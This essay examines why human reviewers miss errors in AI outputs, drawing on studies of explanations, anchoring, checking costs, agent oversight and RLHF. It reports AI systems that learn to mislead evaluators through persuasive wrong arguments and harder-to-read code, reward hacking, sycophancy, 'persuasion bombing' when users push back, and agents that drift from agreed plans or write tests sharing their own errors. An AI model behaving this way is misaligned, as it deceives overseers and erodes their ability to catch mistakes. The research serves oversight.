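Six of the 11 used a tool whose charts show how the model actually works, because that type of model adds up a separate contribution from each fact. The explanations were therefore faithful, but people had difficulty reading them. A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists supported the main findings. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. These tools explain models that work on tables of data, so the figures don't carry over to reasoning text. The findings do show that professional training and a faithful explanation are not enough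 to prevent misreading.

A caseworker can often check a single claim against the payslips without knowing which sentence caused which. But she needs to know the cause when she wants to change what the software does next. If she corrects the remark about the flatmate but the refusal depended on the wages, her correction won't change the refusal. She also needs to know the cause when she reports a fault to the vendor, who may otherwise fix the wrong part.

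Overseers make mistakes partly because reasoning text is hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was long and repetitive, and they lost track when the model went back and corrected itself. They also looked for errors in different places, some in the initial plan and others in key assumptions or repeated passages, so two caseworkers who read the same page may have checked different things. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) turned reasoning text into interactive diagrams. In a controlled study, people who used the diagrams understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort than those who read the raw text. However, even a clear diagram of the written reasoning doesn't show whether the model used that reasoning.

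### Wrong confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability. The probability of the chosen option, called the *model's confidence*, is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally don't see it and have to infer how sure the model is from its words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of this information users lose. The study showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

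People's estimates were further from the truth than the model's own confidence, a difference the researchers call the *calibration gap*. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the model. Some of this may come from the questions, which the researchers picked to cover the whole range of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% of them right, and anyone who expected a chatbot to do better would have overestimated it.

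That doesn't explain the *discrimination gap*, which concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A person who trusts every answer too much could still trust the right ones more than the wrong ones, but people who had read the standard explanations barely did. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model's confidence was higher for the right one in 75% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about their reliability, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

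Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. In signal detection terms, length shifted the criterion but left sensitivity unchanged. A caseworker who reacted this way would approve more decisions, both right and wrong, if the vendor lengthened the explanations.

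Cues other than length probably mislead overseers too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

People did respond sensibly to plain statements of doubt, such as "I am not sure". So Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers did not become more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

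Unlike these participants, a caseworker can open the payslip or ask a colleague, so knowing when to doubt an answer is more useful to her. It is unclear whether the gaps are as large with today's models, because the study used three old models and questions with short answers.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who flagged an error in a flawed piece of reasoning reported much less trust in it than those who missed the error. Those who missed it trusted the flawed reasoning about as much as people trusted reasoning without errors. So a reader who overlooks an error isn't left with a vague sense that something is off, and she has no reason to read the file again.

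The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study sometimes noticed suspicious features of a model but were still confident in it and leaned towards putting it into use. This happened even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, although less among the more experienced ones. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available, which has no bearing on whether a particular model works.

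### Wrong scope

An explanation can skip a step that the reader assumes the model checked, even though it may not have. For example, the software might write that the flatmate pays half the rent and that the household's joint income is therefore over the limit. It doesn't say whether the flatmate is a partner, and if he isn't, his income might not count. *Critical or Compliant?* warns that readers who think a missing step was too obvious to mention may accept the argument without asking whether the unstated premise is true.

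Reviewers can make the same mistake about their own checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee AI agents that write and change code. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. They put much of their effort into preparation, setting limits, agreeing a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent work, and many relied on shortcuts when reviewing the result because agents produced more code than they could comfortably read.

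One shortcut was to assume that the agent would follow its plan. One developer said they looked only at the plan and the result, adding "I don't care what it does in between". Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, and a bad plan is worth catching early. But another developer in the same study said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. A third had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the project. A reviewer who has approved the plan still has to check whether the agent followed it.

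Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs the program on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose the welfare office's programmers use an agent to rewrite the part of the software that calculates income, and the new code passes tests on 200 old claims. If those claims are a random sample of the claims the office receives, code that gets 1.5% of claims wrong would have about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of passing all 200. Passing is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 1.5%, but in an office with 50,000 claims a year, that would still allow up to 750 wrong calculations annually.

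The result means less if the sample isn't random. When every test claim involves a single employer, 200 passes don't show whether the code works for claimants with two. Agents often write the tests too, and an agent that misunderstands a rule may get it wrong in both the code and the test. Several of the developers knew that everything depended on the quality of the tests. One argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure that the specification captured exactly what the client wanted. This position is coherent, but it moves the work of oversight to the specification and the tests, where somebody has to do it with equal care.

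Others skimmed the function names, the agent's summary of its changes or its stated reasons, and checked that these fitted together. One developer was satisfied when the work matched the agent's reasons for it. This kind of check can expose contradictions, but it can't catch a mistake that the work and the explanation share.

Developers relied on the agent most in the areas they knew least. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Someone new to a language can mostly judge whether code looks like other code, and may miss a mistake that an experienced Go programmer would spot. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Agreement is good evidence when the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents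 that learned from similar material may misread the same rule in the same way.

The interviews record what developers say they do, not how many faults they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, where a quick look is less risky. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the interview study, see the same interviews as a sign that oversight is weakening.

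Some developers adjusted their checks to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Another approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would later need to know exactly how it worked to make decisions. Both knew what they had left unread, but someone who later sees only that a developer approved the code does not, and may assume that the first developer checked as much as the second.

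## Why do people accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible justification?

Suppose the welfare software counts a claimant's flatmate as her partner and refuses the claim because their joint income is over the limit. Its explanation cites the right regulation and adds up the wages correctly. In a letter further down the file, the landlord says the two answered separate advertisements and rent separate rooms. The caseworker understands the explanation and could find the letter within minutes, but she approves the refusal without checking the file.

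The caseworker may accept the wrong answer for at least three reasons. She may take the coherence of the explanation as a sign that it is true. She may be *anchored*, meaning that the answer she saw first pulls her judgement towards it. Or she may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. All three can apply to the same file, but they call for different remedies. For example, more time per file makes checking easier, but she will still have seen the answer first.

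### When a check pays

A reviewer who weighs costs against benefits should check an output when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as she believes it to be, L is the loss if a wrong output goes through, and c is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that a check always finds the error.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 200 euros, checking a claim takes 10 euros' worth of a reviewer's time, and the software gets 10% of claims wrong. If the reviewer knows this, she expects to lose 0.10 × 200 = 20 euros by skipping the check, so she checks. Then she reads a justification that persuades her the chance of an error is only 2%. The expected loss now seems to be 0.02 × 200 = 4 euros, less than the cost of checking, so she doesn't check. But the software is still wrong 10% of the time, so the real expected loss is still 20 euros. Over 1,000 such claims, she saves 10,000 euros in checking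 time but lets through 100 errors, which cost 20,000 euros.

She applied the rule correctly both times. The justification only had to bring her estimate below 5% (10 ÷ 200), where checking is no longer worthwhile. It could do that without proving to her that the flatmate was a partner.

Sometimes she would be right to relax, because a good justification can be evidence that the answer is correct. Under Bayes' rule, a convincing justification should lower her estimate of the chance of error from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 2% (odds of 1 to 49) only if such justifications are more than five times as common among right answers as among wrong ones (49 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.4). If the software writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, her estimate should stay at 10%.

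People often have good reason to check a human colleague's answer less carefully when it comes with a plausible justification. Someone who can write two orderly paragraphs about the joint-income rule has probably studied it. But a language model can write equally orderly paragraphs for almost any conclusion, and training on human approval may make its wrong answers even more convincing.

### Reasons that hang together

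In 2021, before chatbots became common, Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted an AI system's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate as a result (recounted in Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*). They accepted more wrong advice as well as more right advice. In terms of the checking rule, the explanations lowered p whether or not the true error rate was lower.

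Language models made it easy to write a fluent explanation for anything. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Measuring only speed and average accuracy would have missed this problem.

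Danry and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that a model had written to deceive. People judged true and false news headlines with help from an AI system. Deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong label of "true" or "false" with no explanation. Explanations with faulty logic were less convincing, so people did pay some attention to whether an argument was valid. But a valid argument can still start from a false premise. The refusal in the flatmate's case follows logically once he counts as a partner, so a caseworker who checks only the logic will find nothing wrong.

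True but irrelevant details can also affect people's judgement. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which of two situations they were in, using signals whose likelihood in each situation they knew. Some signals were equally likely in both, so they carried no information. Under Bayes' rule, these signals should not change an estimate, but participants often changed theirs in a way consistent with treating both situations as equally likely. They did this most often when the signals appeared as clues in a story and less often when the problem was about drawing from an urn. They hardly did it at all when the same story included an explicit statement that there was no new information.

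Something similar could happen with the claim. Suppose the caseworker is 80% sure that the flatmate is not a partner, and the software adds that he and the claimant shop at the same supermarket. Flatmates and couples are about equally likely to do this, so she should stay at 80%, but the detail may move her towards 50%. The experiment therefore helps to explain how padding can weaken a correct objection. It is weaker evidence that padding makes people sure of a wrong answer, because it moved people's estimates towards 50%.

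*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI's predictions somewhat more when they came with narrative explanations than when they were shown alone. Accuracy stayed about the same however persuasive the text was, though there were early signs that very persuasive text brought diminishing returns or made decisions worse. A safeguard should raise accuracy, so these results don't support adding such explanations as one.

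A plain number may help a reviewer more than an explanation, because it bears directly on the p in her calculation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes controlled studies by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues. In one experiment, people who saw a fluent explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while people who saw only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right caught 37.5%. But the differences across the four kinds of support they compared narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). In August 2026, the researchers dropped the phrase "persuasion paradox" from their title and concluded that no form of support works best everywhere. The gap between the two percentages is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't enough evidence to justify removing explanations.

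### Seeing the answer first

A wrong answer can influence people without any justification. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number had no connection to the question, but the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

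An anchor would work a little differently for a caseworker, who makes a yes-or-no decision. She sees the software's answer, "refuse" or "grant", and looks for a reason to change it. When the evidence is mixed, she may find too little to overturn either answer, and so keep whichever one she was shown. If she writes down her own judgement before she sees the software's, she at least has a second starting point.

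Anchoring is hard to tell from sensible deference, though, because the software, unlike the wheel, is usually right. An experiment could separate the two by showing reviewers recommendations they know to be random. Any shift towards those recommendations would suggest anchoring, because reviewers would have no reason to defer to them.

### The experiment at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment that separates the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of reading reasons for it. They ran it in 2024 with MIT Solve, an organisation that supports new ventures with a social purpose. They drew 48 entries at random from the 531 submitted to a competition on fair access to health care. The evaluators were 72 experts (staff, judges and others connected with MIT Solve) and 156 outsiders, mostly business students. Together they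 made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go forward.

MIT Solve rejects any entry that fails one or more of five criteria. Its staff regard three as objective: whether the product has reached at least the prototype stage, whether it addresses the competition's question, and whether it uses technology. The other two are subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to merit outside review.

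The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions. In the first, evaluators had no AI recommendation. In the second, they saw whether the language model GPT-4 would pass or fail the application on each criterion. In the third, they also saw its written reasons. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. The table gives the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's, including decisions evaluators made without seeing its recommendation.

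| Entries | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The recommendation itself raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the reasons added only 2 more. For entries that GPT-4 would reject, the reasons added about 5 points.

Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 failed an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. On objective criteria, seeing the reasons made no significant difference. An evaluator can check an application for a prototype, but has no comparable way to check a claim that an idea lacks quality. Experts and outsiders reacted alike, so knowing the field gave no visible protection against this effect.

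The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for most participants. When GPT-4 failed an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they could see its reasons. Closer reading may have exposed weak reasons, or people who already disagreed may have looked for support.

Following GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers had set it to require a score of at least 75% on every criterion, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. Some of the extra rejections may reflect that strict standard.

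The later versions of the study compare the decisions with experts' own assessments of the entries. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI conditions produced better screening than people working alone. Recommendations with reasons did not improve screening more than recommendations alone, and the reasons may have led evaluators to reject more entries that were unconventional but had high potential. The evaluators agreed more with reasons that were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, which suggests that they used coherence as a shortcut. But one model wrote the reasons for all five criteria, so their consistency is weak evidence that they were right.

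In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the journalist Heather Wright (2026) reports a stronger result from a 2026 version, quoting the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions. Recommendations with narrative explanations did not, even though people followed them more. The researchers concluded that the narratives suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators who saw reasons rejected more entries that an expert panel would have let through. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the panel had four members, and these evaluators also let through fewer entries that the panel would have rejected.

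The 2025 and 2026 versions both report that adding written reasons to the AI's recommendations did not improve decisions. They differ on whether people given reasons did better than people with no AI. Even the 2026 result would not prove that recommendations work better without reasons, because the difference between the two conditions may be due to chance even if only one of them beats unaided screening by a statistically significant margin. Whether the extra rejections did harm depends on the purpose of the screening. A funder that turns away a good project may never see it again, while an office that screens payments for fraud might accept some false alarms.

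The time limit also matters, because evaluators had only two and a half minutes for each whole entry. GPT-4's reasons were about 200 words long. If evaluators saw that much for each of the five criteria, they had 1,000 words to read, which takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hurried reviewers, who are common, but weaker evidence about a caseworker who has half an hour.

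### What disagreement costs

A reviewer who rejects an AI system's output may also have to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task (attaching labels or values to data). Some participants also had to supply the right answer whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This extra work made them correct less and accept more wrong suggestions.

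With this cost included, a check pays only when p × (L − f) > c, where f is the value in euros of the time the reviewer spends correcting an error. Suppose a caseworker who overrides a refusal must recalculate the claim and write a report, which takes 120 euros' worth of work. At the true error rate of 10%, a check is then worth 0.10 × (200 − 120) = 8 euros, less than the 10 it costs. She now has a reason to skip the check even though no justification has misled her.

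The reviewer's loss from an error may also differ from everyone else's. Say a wrongful refusal costs the family 2,000 euros but costs the caseworker only the equivalent of 200, through complaints and extra work. If the software improves and gets only 1% of claims wrong, a check is worth 20 euros to the family and 2 to her. To make a check worth 10 euros of her time, the office would have to raise her loss from an error above 1,000 euros. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches a similar conclusion, that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as those systems become more reliable.

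Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment with recruiters who worked with AI advice of varying quality. The HBS AI Institute summarises his argument as a risk of "falling asleep at the wheel", because people have less reason to make an effort when the tool seems very good. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among office workers in a Microsoft survey, where those with more confidence in generative AI said they did less critical thinking. One respondent used AI to save time and so had little time left to consider the result. The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, and confident users may also have been doing easier tasks.

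People sometimes avoid an explanation even when it would take almost no time to read. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had people act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans. An AI system told them which applicants were riskier, and they could choose to see why. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that they often chose not to, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid, presumably because a loan officer who learns that a rating is biased has to either ignore the bias or risk the bonus.

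Questioning the system is an easy way to check its answer, but it can leave the reviewer with more persuasion and no new evidence. State of AI, a website that summarises research, describes Randazzo and colleagues' field study of more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When consultants checked facts, pushed back or pointed out an inconsistency, the language model often defended its original answer with flattery, unrequested dashboards and authoritative-sounding comparisons. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A caseworker who asks the software whether the flatmate is really a partner could get a longer argument that he is, so the landlord's letter would be a faster way to settle the question.

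### Explanations that make checking cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, an explanation that makes checking easier should lead them to check more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, explanations reduced overreliance. Tracing a marked route to see whether it runs into a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference, since people could solve it themselves. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more, as expected if they weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

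In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos explains why earlier studies had not found that explanations reduce overreliance. In one of them, people could check an AI system's work on a reading task by doing the task themselves or by studying the system's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so people tended to accept the system's answer.

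In the example above, the justification lowered the caseworker's estimate to 2%, so a check that cost 10 euros seemed worth only 4. If the explanation also pointed to the exact document and line for each claim, a check might cost her only 2 euros, and she would check even though she still believed errors were rare. An explanation can therefore make her overconfident and still improve the result if it lowers the cost of checking enough.

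A short explanation can still be hard to check. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave people a forecast of what each lending decision would earn, which nobody could verify until the borrower repaid or defaulted. People relied on the AI's recommendations more than they did with no explanation or with one based on the applicant's features. The increase was largest when the recommendations were wrong, so the participants became worse at telling good advice from bad. This was a pilot study with lay people, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

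Explanations can also be used to warn the reviewer about the system. Daish and colleagues had 48 people without professional experience decide whether to grant parole. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased by ethnicity. Their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they worked alone. Compared with recommendations without charts, the charts improved fairness only marginally, but participants also performed the task better.

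The bias figures in the charts came from a random number generator, not a real model, and the researchers balanced the recommendations so that the advice would favour no group. People therefore can't have learned much from the figures about which recommendations were wrong. A more likely explanation is that a warning about bias made people more careful in general, which would mean it raised their p. It is unclear how long that would last in an office where the same warning appeared on every file.

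These results conflict less than they seem to, because the explanations served different purposes. Narrative reasons are most likely to cause induced acceptance when the criterion is a matter of judgement, the reviewer is in a hurry, and nothing in the file can quickly prove the reasons wrong. Overreliance should fall when the explanation points to something she can verify faster than she could decide the case herself. The explanation should make little difference to how often she checks when she could easily do the task alone, or when following the explanation is as much work as the task. A warning may help if she still has the time and the means to act on it.

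The caseworker may or may not be able to check the claim about the flatmate. If the software had to name a document for every fact it relied on, it would either have none to cite for "partner" or cite a landlord's letter that contradicts it, and she could see the problem in seconds. But many files have no such letter, and whether two people are a couple depends on how they share money, meals and holidays. If the software wrote two more paragraphs on that question, she would have more statements to agree with but still couldn't look anything up.

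## Does training AI on human approval make its errors more convincing?

The language model inside the welfare software learned to write partly from people's opinions of its earlier answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers ask people to rate answers or pick the better of two. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

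Developers want correct answers, but ratings record only what people approve, which includes wrong answers whenever raters miss the errors. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the welfare software, and raters approve 90% of the right answers from each. Version A is right on 60% of claims, and raters approve 30% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66%. Version B is right on only 55% of claims, but its arguments are more persuasive and raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, so its approval rate is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 76.5%. Training on approval therefore favours B, even though more than a third of B's approved answers are wrong (27 ÷ 76.5), compared with less than a fifth of A's (12 ÷ 66).

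A model can also win approval honestly. The approval rate is

p × a + (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that people approve, and w is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Version A could match B's 76.5% without fooling anyone more often, by being right 77.5% of the time. Which way training goes depends on how hard each improvement is to learn and how much it pays. For version A, one more percentage point of accuracy adds a − w = 0.6 points of approval, and one more point of accepted errors adds 1 − p = 0.4. For version B, the figures are 0.3 and 0.45. The worse people are at telling B's right answers from its wrong ones, the less B gains from being right. If they can't tell at all, accuracy earns nothing.

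### A test with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first systematic study of this effect. They had people judge the answers that small language models gave before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model had produced an answer.

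The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other was a specialised model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

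| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were trying at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

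Before the training, the reading model might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, which revealed its error. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its choice, and evaluators found its invented evidence more believable. The programs written after training were harder to read and contained fewer of the common slips that evaluators looked for. In one example, such a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

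Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of imitated approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### Faults in the experiment

While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the program cut the reading passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could only score how good an argument sounded. In their rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

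They then repaired the reading task for the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model that could handle it, and having the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything either. That describes many workplaces reasonably well, but the original paper had presented its set-up as standard and had not mentioned cutting the passages.

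The criticism is limited too, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming task had milder faults. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

When the critics restored the cut passages and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but they no longer saw what they call reward hacking, where the reward rises while accuracy falls. This suggests that the original result was fragile. However, their definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, and only human evaluators could show whether this happened with the new model.

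The percentages from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The experiment is better evidence about cases where the model can't work out the right answer and the rater can't check it. The repaired version agrees with the arithmetic above, because a model that could gain approval by being right did so. A welfare office could face both situations. A model can learn to add up payslips correctly, and raters can check its sums. But the file may not show either of them whether two flatmates are a couple, in which case raters would approve whichever answer was argued better.

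### Agreeing with the user

Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They distinguish paid annotators' ratings from ordinary users' feedback, and say that optimising for user feedback has already had this effect in working products.

Users may reward agreement in particular. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) reports that the reward models learned the same preference. Cheng and colleagues later found that models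 supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models sided with users more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models more than less sycophantic ones. They also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

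Software can repeat a caseworker's own mistake back to her as if it were a second opinion. She might ask, "They look like a couple to me, is the refusal right?" and get a yes. If the software would also have agreed with a colleague who thought they were just flatmates, its answer is no evidence that the refusal is right, but she may now feel surer and leave the landlord's letter unread.

Crude flattery is easier to notice than a well-argued mistake. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering to be reliable. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually discover a failed training run by reading a few outputs, and that well-argued mistakes may convince developers just as they convince other people.

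### When an AI sets out to persuade

Current models can be very persuasive when asked to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations, most of them about British policy questions (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and earned performance bonuses. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

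Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. With those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The total number of claims each group made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little idea when their partner was wrong. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

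In another experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

The experts in these experiments competed with the AI at persuasion, and the people it persuaded were paid participants from an online panel, so the results don't show that AI can talk experts into a wrong judgement in their own field. Policy opinions also have no agreed correct answers, and participants had no file to check and no duty to find mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI could persuade human auditors, but did not test it.

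The experiments don't show what made the models persuasive, either. The researchers did not compare them with models that had never been through RLHF. They also instructed the models to persuade, mostly by supplying information, which is different from training a model to please people.

The finding about the number of claims is the most relevant to a reviewer. The policy conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. At a minute per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than half an hour, so a reviewer with only 14 minutes would have to take most of them on trust. Longer explanations had a similar effect in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

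Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The gain in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections that are months away, but it doesn't help much with review, because the office sends out a refusal soon after the caseworker approves it.

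### From weak review to worse training

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight could make future AI systems harder to oversee. Developers train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by what users approve. If tired users approve fluent but unexamined plans, training may teach the agents to produce more of them. Overseers would then find it even easier to approve without checking. The argument needs all of the following premises:

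| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Developers use human feedback to train models and user behaviour to judge agents | Common practice |
| Overseers check less well after long use of AI | Partly tested, with some evidence from users' own reports |
| Developers count hasty approvals as successes | Assumed, and likely to vary between developers |
| Training on such approvals makes mistakes more convincing | Tested by Wen and colleagues, in a disputed set-up |
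| More convincing outputs lead people to check less | Partly tested in short experiments |
| The effects build up over repeated rounds of training | Untested |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", which is fair given the table. Separate studies support several of the links, but they used different people, models and tasks. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to train a model on real overseers' approvals, have the same people oversee it, and measure over several rounds whether they caught fewer errors. They would also need a comparison group whose model learned only from approvals that someone had checked.

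Even if every premise holds, the effect depends on how reviewers fail. Suppose they become so careless that they approve 90% of answers regardless of content. Versions A and B then both score 90%, so training no longer favours truth, but it doesn't favour persuasiveness either. B gains an advantage only if reviewers still react to something, such as a confident summary, and reject A's clumsier mistakes. Reviewers who read quickly and judge answers by how they sound would therefore strengthen this loop more than reviewers who don't read at all.

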